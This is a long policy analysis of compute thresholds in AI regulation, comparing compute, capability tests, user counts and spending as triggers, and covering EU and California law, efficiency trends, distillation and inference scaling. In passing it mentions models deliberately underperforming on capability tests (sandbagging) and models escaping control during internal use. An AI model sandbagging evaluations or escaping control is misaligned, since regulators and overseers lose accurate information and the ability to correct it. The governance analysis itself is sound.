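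Ball doubts that this measure will last, because compute is a cost that companies try to reduce. He contrasts it with Dodd-Frank, the American banking law, which regulates banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. Banks may dislike the extra rules, but they generally still want to grow. AI developers want to get the same result with less compute even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

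He then describes a dilemma. If the government keeps raising the threshold to match the frontier, the rules cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability with less compute. If it leaves the threshold at about 10^26, cheaper computing will eventually bring much of the industry under the rules.

Both halves of the dilemma are objections to the filter, since they concern who escapes it and who gets caught. Ball also thinks that covering only the largest companies would achieve little, because they already take safety seriously and test their models. This argument is weaker, because a reporting rule exists so that a government doesn't have to take a company's word for that. Ball would also keep reporting requirements at "frontier compute" levels, to give policymakers "some peace of mind". He objects to heavier regulation triggered by compute, so his position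 is closer to Heim and Koessler's than the title of his essay suggests.

### Tests, users, revenue and spending

Any replacement has to do the same job, which is to pick out developers early and cheaply. The likely candidates fail in different places.

| Criterion | Known before training? | How a developer might avoid it | Caught wrongly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Leave part of the work out of the count | Large models that turn out weak or harmless | Efficient, specialised and fine-tuned models |
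| Capability tests | No | Choose easy tests, or train the model to fail them | Capable models with good safeguards | Models whose abilities the testers fail to bring out |
| Number of users | No | Difficult, but nobody can count the users of open weights | Popular, harmless products | Stolen models, and models still inside the company |
| Company revenue | Mostly | Move sales to another company | Large firms in other industries | Well-funded laboratories with few customers |
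| Spending on AI research or compute | Mostly | Relabel the spending or split it up | Big spenders with harmless models | Strong models built cheaply |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers want to know. Heim and Koessler rate the tests' correlation with risk as "medium to high", against "medium" for compute, in a ranking they call a first pass. But a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's score a lot, and a failed attempt to make a model do something doesn't prove that it can't. A developer can choose favourable tests, or a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Thorough testing is also expensive, so a law that required every developer to do it, to find out who needed regulating, would most burden the universities and small firms that a compute threshold exempts.

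Sources disagree about whether compute or test results are easier to check. Heim and Koessler think compute is easier for outsiders to verify, because checking a test result requires expertise and access to the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that an outsider with access can rerun a test, whereas confirming a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's hardware. Compute is easier to check if a cloud company keeps the records and must share them, while test results are easier to check if the regulator has access to the model and people who can run the tests.

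Users are easy to count after release, and the EU already does this for online platforms, which face extra duties above 45 million monthly users. The count is a reasonable guide to the damage a faulty product could do, but it doesn't help with a model that is stolen before release or one that escapes control while only its developer is using it.

#### Regulating the company

The most developed alternative is to regulate companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, July 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies that spend more than a set amount per year on AI research and development or on compute. Ball wrote his part before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

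Their main example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had trained its o1 models to reason step by step before answering, and o1-mini outperformed many larger frontier models in mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition of a covered model. A rule that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered it, along with any later small model that proved unexpectedly capable. Caputo (2025) similarly argues that rules based on pre-training compute lose their justification if developers improve their models by other means.

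A company-level rule also covers risks that don't belong to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a developer's internal safety systems or someone stealing a secret training method. It avoids some questions about which models are regulated, too. Suppose a company uses a regulated model to invent a more efficient design, then trains a successor that stays below the threshold. A company-level rule covers the successor anyway. Under a model-level rule, lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor is regulated because of how it was developed. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could settle such questions, but that different states would settle them differently.

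Spending works fairly well as a filter. A company knows its budget in advance, and its accounts show what it spent the previous year. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so an agency would have a short list. Companies could try to relabel their spending or divide it among subsidiaries, but a statute can count affiliates' spending together, as California's does with revenue. However, a spending rule misses a developer that builds a powerful model cheaply, just as a compute threshold misses an efficient model.

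#### What the California Report concluded

Governor Newsom commissioned the California Report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. A working group led by Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li published it in June 2025. The report advises lawmakers to start with the purpose of a law and choose a threshold that fits it. An exemption based on revenue or staff makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups. Test results suit a law against misuse, and a measure of impact, such as the number of users, suits a law against large-scale disruption. The report then advises lawmakers to ask when the figure becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it.

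The report calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". Small companies can build influential and risky models, as China's DeepSeek had just shown, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount. Such a threshold could also catch a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. These objections apply most strongly to thresholds based on headcount or total revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose paper came out three weeks later, count only spending on AI, which largely resolves the problem with companies in other industries but not the one with small developers like DeepSeek.

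The report's advice on compute is close to Heim and Koessler's. Lawmakers should not use it alone, and if they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. The report finds test results and observed impact promising, but nobody has settled which tests to trust, and developers of open models often can't see how people use them. It also recommends that a law let officials update the threshold or replace the metric altogether. Over sixty people and organisations commented on the draft. Those who discussed compute thresholds disagreed on whether to keep them, but all accepted that they have significant flaws.

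The report also warns against letting companies decide whether a law covers them. It cites earlier AI rules in New York, where doing so led to widespread "null compliance".

Whether combining criteria helps depends on how lawmakers combine them. A law that applies when either of two conditions holds misses fewer developers than one that requires both, but it raises more false alarms. California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold. This protects start-ups, which was one of the law's aims, but it misses more developers. The European act is closer to requiring only one condition, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

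### Three invented developers

Three developers, all invented, show how much the choice matters:

- Alder is a large laboratory with $8 billion in revenue, $6 billion in yearly AI spending and 200 million monthly users. It has found a very efficient training method. Its new model took only 6 x 10^24 FLOP, matches the best in the world, and can help a beginner break into company networks. None of Alder's earlier models passed 10^25.
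- Birch is a start-up with $20 million in revenue, $300 million in yearly AI spending and half a million users. It put most of its money into one run of 2 x 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $200 million at Clark's prices. The model is mediocre, and tests find nothing dangerous.
- Cedar is a small firm with $5 million in revenue and 3,000 users. It downloaded an open model that another company had trained with 4 x 10^25 FLOP, and spent 10^23 FLOP of its own on fine-tuning. The new version no longer refuses harmful requests and is much better at hacking.

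Suppose that a spending rule starts at $1 billion a year and a user rule at 45 million a month.

| Criterion | Alder (dangerous) | Birch (harmless) | Cedar (dangerous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 or 10^26 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Capability tests | Caught, after training | Cleared, after training | Caught, if anyone tests it |
| More than 45 million users | Caught, after release | Missed | Missed |
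| Revenue above $500 million | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| AI spending above $1 billion | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| California's heavier duties (compute and revenue) | Missed | Missed; lighter duties apply | Missed |
| EU rules for systemic risk (compute or designation) | Caught, if the Commission designates it | Caught; may contest it | Missed |
| Compute or spending first, then tests | Caught | Caught, then cleared | Missed |

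In these cases, a compute threshold on its own catches only the harmless developer. But the cases are deliberately difficult. Every criterion in the table would work for a large, popular laboratory whose biggest model is also its most dangerous.

Birch can also be called a false alarm only in hindsight, because nobody could have known before the run that the model would disappoint. A regulator who ignored one of the largest training runs in the world would have taken a considerable risk. The spending rule excludes Birch at $1 billion but would cover it at $250 million, so that rule depends on a well-chosen number as much as a compute threshold does.

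Alder is the best argument for a company-level rule. The EU could reach it through designation, but officials would first have to notice how capable the model was, probably after its release. A spending rule would have covered Alder before training began. A regime triggered by either compute or spending, with tests to decide what happens next, handles both Alder and Birch correctly. Neither Heim and Koessler nor Ball and Ramakrishnan propose exactly this, but it is compatible with both arguments.

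None of the early filters would catch Cedar. Its fine-tuning took less than a hundredth of the compute that would make it a provider under the European guidelines, and is even further below California's threshold. Lowering the threshold for fine-tuning to 10^23 would catch it, but a run of that size costs only about $100,000, so the rule would also cover many ordinary businesses. Tests would expose the danger, but only if someone knew to pick this model from the thousands of modified models on the internet.

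The better opportunity comes earlier, with the company that released the original model. That company used 4 x 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, so it has to evaluate its model. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators fine-tune a model themselves to find out the most it can do. An evaluator who did that before release could discover roughly what Cedar would later build, while the developer could still keep the weights private.

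## Does a fixed threshold keep its meaning?

The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and California set its at 10^26 in 2025. Neither number adjusts automatically. Developers use more compute to train models every year, so more models cross the thresholds, including many that are no longer exceptional. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute, so models below the thresholds come to have some of the capabilities that lawmakers meant to cover.

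### More models every year

Cottier and Owen forecast how many models will pass various thresholds in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). They first estimate the size of each future year's largest training run from spending on chips, the computation a dollar buys, and the length of the run. They then assume that other runs will trail the largest roughly as they have since 2010, and count how many exceed each threshold.

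In their data, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. If past trends continue, the number of models above that threshold will reach 10 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Two other scenarios show how much the count depends on investment and the number of developers.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Notable new models in 2030 | Total above 10^26 by 2027 | Total above 10^26 by 2030 |
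|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | about 80 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop increasing their investment. The count still reaches 61, because by then the largest runs are far above 10^26 and ordinary runs have reached it. In the median scenario, 10^26 is a frontier amount of compute in 2025 but an average amount for a notable model in 2030.

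The true totals are probably higher, because Epoch AI counts only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many users, and treats a base model and its later versions as one. The notability rule excludes few models near the frontier, since almost every very large model is notable, but it excludes many at lower compute levels. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable.

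*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It uses the same Epoch dataset, so it isn't independent confirmation. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above that threshold, and Epoch named another 22 that it thought were below it but couldn't rule out. The list is too old to test the forecast of ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and developers now publish fewer of the details needed to test it.

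Most European duties apply to each model, while California's heavier duties apply to the company, so an increase in the number of models above the threshold adds more work in Europe than in California. If the number doubles, the European regulator has roughly twice as many evaluations to read, but a company that trains ten large models still publishes one framework in California. Cottier and Owen forecast the number of models but not the number of developers, which they name as a subject for further work.

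Raising the threshold would shorten the list, though not for long. In the median forecast, the first models above 10^27 arrive about a year after the first above 10^26, and more than 100 models exceed 10^27 by 2030.

### The same ability for less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by the same factor each year, a short formula gives the time it takes to fall tenfold:

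years for a tenfold fall = 1 / log10(yearly factor)

At a factor of 3 a year, the logarithm is 0.48 and the answer is 2.1 years. Unfortunately, researchers disagree widely about the factor.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest recent estimate, about 1.6x a year if the training data and model size stay the same. Several other estimates are near 3x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three of them: Epoch's finding that the required training compute halves about every eight months (2.8x a year), a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 3x from *The Price of Progress* (2025).

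MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher figure. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its researcher took several scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis. For each score, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. He averaged the lines, using weights he chose by judgement, and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls 60-fold a year, halving every two months.

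Some of the individual lines are less steep. Commenting on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a reader converted the results for three middling scores into 16x to 26x a year. The reader thought even this range might be slightly high, but 3x was too low.

| Yearly improvement | Where the figure comes from | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed two years later for what once took 10^25 |
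|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 4.9 years | 3.9 x 10^24 |
| 3x | *The Price of Progress*; similar to Epoch's eight-month halving | 2.1 years | 1.1 x 10^24 |
| 6x | A middle value, for illustration | 1.3 years | 2.8 x 10^23 |
| 16x | The low end of the reader's conversion | 0.8 years | 3.9 x 10^22 |
| 60x | MIRI's weighted average | 0.6 years | 2.8 x 10^21 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* studies the cost of running a model, not training one. It finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, the paper looks only at open models, where competition affects prices less, and divides out the falling price of hardware. This leaves a decline of about 3-fold a year. The result is only indirect evidence about a training threshold,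 because a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

Gundlach's figure leaves out better training data, which may be the largest part of the improvement. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI suspects that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really progress in data quality. It estimates the overall gain as severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that the evidence is thin. Dropping some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

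MIRI's method counts everything that raises a benchmark score, including better data, distillation and training in step-by-step reasoning. It also counts gains that aren't real, because test questions have had more chances to end up in newer models' training data and developers have had more time to tune those models to popular benchmarks. Studies of pre-training alone understate the gains because they leave out distillation and post-training.

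A regulator needs the broad measure, excluding gains from benchmark tuning. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can help someone build a weapon, it doesn't matter whether better data or a better algorithm made that possible. The right figure is therefore probably above 3x, but it is unlikely to be 60x for long. At that rate, developers could match a 10^25 FLOP model after two years with less than 1 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. The 60x estimate makes more sense as a description of how quickly other developers catch up in the months after a new capability appears.

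Even 3x a year is fast compared with legislation. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. At that rate, a capability that required 10^25 FLOP when the Act was adopted required about 10^24 when the powers took effect.

Small and open models show the same trend more directly. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag between open and closed models in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, though some open models are large enough to exceed the thresholds themselves.

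#### Which way should the number move?

The growing number of models above a fixed threshold is a reason to raise it, while improving efficiency is a reason to lower it. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 and wants to restore its original effect two years later. If the threshold is meant to single out the few largest models, it should rise to about 2 x 10^27, because the largest runs grow 4.6x a year on Cottier and Owen's trend. If it is meant to catch a particular dangerous capability, and efficiency improves 3x a year, it should fall to about 10^25. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 200.

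Lawmakers therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models improve. California's law is about catastrophic risks such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and a capability of that kind is no less dangerous once more advanced models exist. Hooker's proposal to examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models would automatically keep the list short, but it would drop a dangerous model once enough stronger ones existed.

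#### GPT-5 and the limits of the trend

Even at the frontier, a better model isn't always a bigger one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that each earlier generation of GPT was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Another step of that size would have meant about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training for GPT-5, but Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

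Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 still probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments, which no threshold counts. Epoch also expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, so GPT-5 is weak evidence that training runs will stop growing. It is better evidence that a threshold set close to the compute used for the largest existing model can miss a later model that outperforms it.

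### Compute that the count leaves out

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to a 2025 essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The essay argues that training compute was a reasonable guide to capability then, but that newer training methods have made it less reliable. The essay's figures cover models from 2025 and earlier.

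The clearest example was reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems step by step, mostly by rewarding correct answers. OpenAI used it for its o1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50 percent and o1 scored 95 percent. The essay estimates that the extra training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

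That comparison depends on an unconfirmed guess that o1 was built on GPT-4o. The gains it shows also came partly from longer answers, not just from training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides a cleaner before-and-after comparison. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent over 8,000 steps of reasoning training, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model.

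A law that adds up pre-training and post-training compute counts every operation equally, however much it contributes, so a model can be more capable than one would expect from its total. But this problem shrinks as reasoning training grows. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was increasing tenfold every three to five months, far faster than for pre-training, and at that pace it would soon have made up half the total. xAI reportedly reached that share with Grok 4. According to Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the company used about 10^26 FLOP on Grok 4's post-training without a large gain in performance. A developer that uses that much compute on reasoning crosses the threshold on that alone. The models that stay below it are small ones with a modest amount of very productive training.

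#### Distillation, synthetic data and reward models

Distillation creates a different problem, because much of the compute behind a distilled model went into training another model. A "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". In distillation in the narrow sense, the student copies the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 percent of the teacher's compute.

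DistilBERT is tiny by today's standards, but large developers use the same method. Meta distilled the small and medium models of its Llama 4 family from a much larger model, Behemoth, whose training compute Epoch AI provisionally estimated at 5.2 x 10^25 FLOP. Making such a student takes compute to train the student, to train the teacher, and to generate the teacher's outputs. Regulators usually count only the compute used to train the student.

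With synthetic data, the student model learns from finished text written by another model. Microsoft's phi-4 relied unusually heavily on such data. The essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimates that generating it, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o, took the equivalent of about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute. The AI Act counts this compute, while Biden's order did not. This has a limited effect, because adding a quarter only moves a model across the European threshold if it was already at 8 x 10^24 FLOP or more. Training GPT-4o, whose abilities made the data useful, took far more compute than generating the data.

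The boundaries of synthetic data are also unclear. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to create practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Others use models to filter human text or add worked steps to a mathematics problem. A rule that counts the compute used for "synthetic data generation" may or may not cover any of these uses.

Regulatory totals also omit the compute behind reward models, which are separate models that grade a system's answers during reinforcement learning. The quality of the grading limits how much the system can learn, and building a reward model can require millions of sample answers. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a general-purpose "verifier" of this kind for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

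#### Tools and scaffolding

Some gains in capability come after training. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a plan of work. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, turns a chat model into a programming agent. The model's training compute stays the same whether it answers questions in a chat window or spends hours working through someone's network.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls these "non-model gains" and gives examples from computer security. Big Sleep, a Google system that combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. In late 2025, a group sponsored by the Chinese state built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code for its operations. Scaffolds cost little compared with a training run, and anyone can copy one whose design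 is known. *Position* also covers gains from restricted assets, such as classified data on weapons or pathogens. No developer can test for these gains in advance. It cites research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would.

Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in seeing regulators split the burden between model developers and the companies that build on their models. But they also want rules for developers as organisations, and they expect model-level rules to remain important. They note that complex scaffolds can gain more from strong models than from weak ones. If so, the most dangerous combinations will often include a model that the threshold already identifies, and the regulator's problem will be testing it with realistic tools.

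### Can a small model think its way past the threshold?

A model can also do better by computing more when it answers. It can reason at greater length, or try many answers and keep the best. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could break governance by compute thresholds altogether. He offered a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 x orders of magnitude of extra inference

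If each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 x 4 = 26.8). Its training compute would be below every threshold now in law, even though it would match models well above all of them.

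Ord has since softened the claim. In the version he published in October 2025, he writes that inference "complicates" the use of thresholds. He now estimates that ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training, so the small model in his example could perform like one trained with anything from 8 x 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP. He also gives more weight to plateaus, the points beyond which extra inference no longer helps. But the plateaus move from one model to another, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more inference compute than o1-mini.

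#### What the 2026 data show

Ord's argument relied on a few studies and demonstrations. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested it on a larger set of results during a fellowship at MIRI. He combined benchmark scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis with Epoch's estimates of training compute. He then grouped the results into ranges by how many tokens the models used, and averaged the ten best scores in each range.

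For models from every half-year he examined, extra inference raised scores by less and less until they levelled off. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually make use of more tokens before their scores levelled off, but he found no consistent change in how much each additional token raised scores. Models with more training compute scored higher at every level of inference.

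Ruiloba Portilla also estimated how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute. To reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude. His conclusion still holds, since an earlier study by Villalobos and Atkinson found that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes one to two orders of magnitude more inference. With his figure, ten times more inference replaces about five times more training compute, which is almost exactly Ord's rule of thumb. With the corrected figure, it replaces about seven times more, which makes training-compute thresholds slightly less effective.

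Token counts may also overstate how much computation the substitution takes, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. Under the usual scaling recipe, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so fourteen times as many tokens would take only four or five times as much computation.

Most of the comparisons are between different models, so they can't separate the effect of inference from other improvements. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day, allow a fairer comparison. Epoch estimates that the larger model took about nine times as much training compute as the smaller one, 4.9 x 10^24 FLOP, which is half the European threshold. The larger model scored higher at every level of inference. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller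 model. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks with tools, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it.

These results count against the strong form of Ord's argument. If extra inference helps small models least on hard tasks, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is unlikely to match one trained with 10^27 FLOP where it matters most. But Ruiloba Portilla looked at single benchmark runs, mostly in science and mathematics, and not at systems that generate many answers and filter them. Goemans and colleagues report that one such method lets a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. The method works best when a computer can check the answer, which is often possible when the task is to break into a computer system.

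The cost of inference is only a partial safeguard against this. A company with millions of users could not afford to run every query with 10,000 times the usual inference, but an attacker may need only a few very good answers. A cautious regulator could assume that heavy inference is worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, and set the threshold at a tenth of the level it would otherwise choose. That margin would cover the trade-off between inference and training seen in the data, but not a future method whose gains from extra inference level off at a much higher point.

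#### Models that train their successors

Inference can also improve the next model. A developer lets a model reason at length, keeps its best answers, and trains a new model to give answers of that quality directly. The developer then repeats the process with the new model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

It has worked very well in one narrow field. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searching through possible moves to strengthen its play. After every 25,000 games, it trained its network to predict the results of that search. Within 72 hours it could win 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it played at a professional level even without the search.

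Unlike Go, most tasks people give language models have no clear rules or definite winner. Ord thought that the cycle might stall quickly or demand ever larger models, and in October 2025 he knew of no laboratory that had made it work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds only circumstantial evidence. Developers now train smaller models on more text than the standard recipe recommends, and model size relative to that recipe has fallen by about half every 15 months. Small models are cheap to run, which makes them suitable for producing training data in bulk, but developers have a simpler reason to build them, since customers pay by the token.

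His other evidence is the falling cost of inference. The price of reaching a given score on the Intelligence Index fell by a median of 73x a year. That estimate depends heavily on the method and the benchmarks. A weighted average without the most extreme group gives 27x, and *The Price of Progress* found only 5x to 10x on its own set of benchmarks. All of these figures imply that reasoning data has become much cheaper to produce, but they don't show that anyone has completed the loop of training models on the reasoning data that models produce.

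If a laboratory did close it, the AI Act would count the compute, since its total includes compute used to generate training data. Timing would be the harder problem. Ord points out that the European threshold requires oversight only once a company places the model on the market, so a laboratory could develop several generations of models internally first. The law isn't entirely settled on this, and *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis that finds the act does apply to systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions.

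### Repairing the number

The most direct fix is to count more of the compute that goes into a model. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 5 x 10^25 FLOP, uses 2 x 10^24 to generate data with it, and trains a student model on that data with 7 x 10^24. The student's own training is below the European threshold. Adding the compute used to generate the data, as the AI Act does, brings the total to 9 x 10^24, still below the threshold. The student exceeds it only if the rule also counts the teacher's training, which brings the total to 5.9 x 10^25.

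Such a rule would put every student of a large teacher above the threshold, even a model small enough to run on a phone. One teacher can have dozens of students, so the list of regulated models, which is already growing quickly, would grow faster. A company that trains a student on a competitor's model, as Microsoft did with phi-4, may not know how much compute the competitor used. Counting the teacher's compute only when the same company trained both models would solve that problem, but it would exempt every company that learns from a rival's model. A lighter option is for the teacher's compute to trigger only a quick test of the student.

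Ord suggests a different change to account for inference, with one threshold at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. He concedes that this would make the rule less clear. The lower threshold would probably also become the main one, because reasoning training is now common among leading models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models more simply asks developers to account for inference compute when they assess risk. This improves the assessment of models above the threshold but doesn't extend it to models below.

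Goemans and colleagues also propose that developers test what someone with a given budget could get a model to do in a given time, because nobody can establish the most it could ever do. This would at least give a regulator a way to specify how much inference and scaffolding a test should include.

Somebody also needs the authority to change the number, and the two main laws differ on this. In the EU, the Commission has that authority. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that Article 51 requires the Commission to keep the criteria in line with the technology, so that the thresholds reflect the state of the art. The Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators through delegated acts, which are rules that it writes itself and that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51 lists better algorithms and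 more efficient hardware as reasons to act.

That instruction does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 to shorten its list, GPT-5 would no longer be covered automatically, based on Epoch's estimate of its compute. If the Commission lowered it to 10^24 to allow for better methods, it would have to deal with many more models, most of them harmless. Its power to designate individual models makes a higher threshold less risky, provided that officials notice the capable models below it. Caputo doubts that this will be easy if many more companies reach the frontier by different routes. He expects the compute figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because a small office can use it to decide where to look.

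California's agencies cannot change the threshold themselves. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes that reflect new technology and research. The threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. New York uses the same number, and unless its legislature made the same change, a model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in the other.

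## Can a threshold stop development?

A trigger slows development only if a regulator, a court, a customer or the developer acts on the reports and test results it produces. A ceiling restrains developers directly, but governments could enforce one only if they knew where the chips were and trusted each other not to cheat. In 2026, the US government took two frontier models offline with an export-control order, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training. The reasons they gave were security risks and test results, not amounts of compute, so these events did not directly test either kind of threshold.

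### How a trigger could slow a developer

Suppose a large company trains a model with 2 x 10^26 FLOP and plans to release it in California, where it has the heavier duties. Suppose also that the model is dangerous enough that the company ought to wait. These duties will delay the release only if several things happen in turn:

1. The company tests for the danger and finds it. In California it picks the tests, and a duty to publish the results gives it a reason not to look too hard.
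2. The finding reaches an outsider who understands it. A short summary can be accurate and still omit what an expert would need to know.
3. The outsider can do something about it. A regulator may be able to impose a fine, an insurer can raise its price, and a customer can buy from someone else.
4. The expected cost to the company exceeds what it would gain by releasing on time, including the business it would lose to a rival that didn't wait.

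Fines are the weakest pressure under the state laws. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about 1 percent of Clark's estimate of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Liability could cost far more. If a company released a model after its own tests predicted a harm, it could hardly argue in court that nobody had foreseen it. But courts act after the damage, and a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is least effective at deterring the largest harms.

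Reputation can discourage development or encourage it, because a report that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws will frighten some customers and attract others.

A trigger may matter more as a first step towards stricter rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how this could happen. At first, developers would only notify the government of a large training run. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, and eventually they would need a regulator's approval before starting. A duty to share test results could similarly become a ban on releasing high-risk models until independent tests satisfy the regulator. Governments could enforce these rules by letting only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

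By then the threshold would have changed from a trigger for obligations into a limit that developers could exceed only with a licence. American lawmakers have so far moved the other way, from SB 1047's proposed ban on unreasonably risky releases to laws that rely on the developer's own framework.

### How low should a ceiling be?

*How to Catch a GPU* compares the numbers in four proposals for a ceiling: MIRI's draft treaty; *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and co-authors; *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre; and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and co-authors.

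| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring above | Limit on post-training | Ban on clusters faster than | Regulation of clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | None given | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and co-authors | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and co-authors | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Licence for changes that increase capability | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
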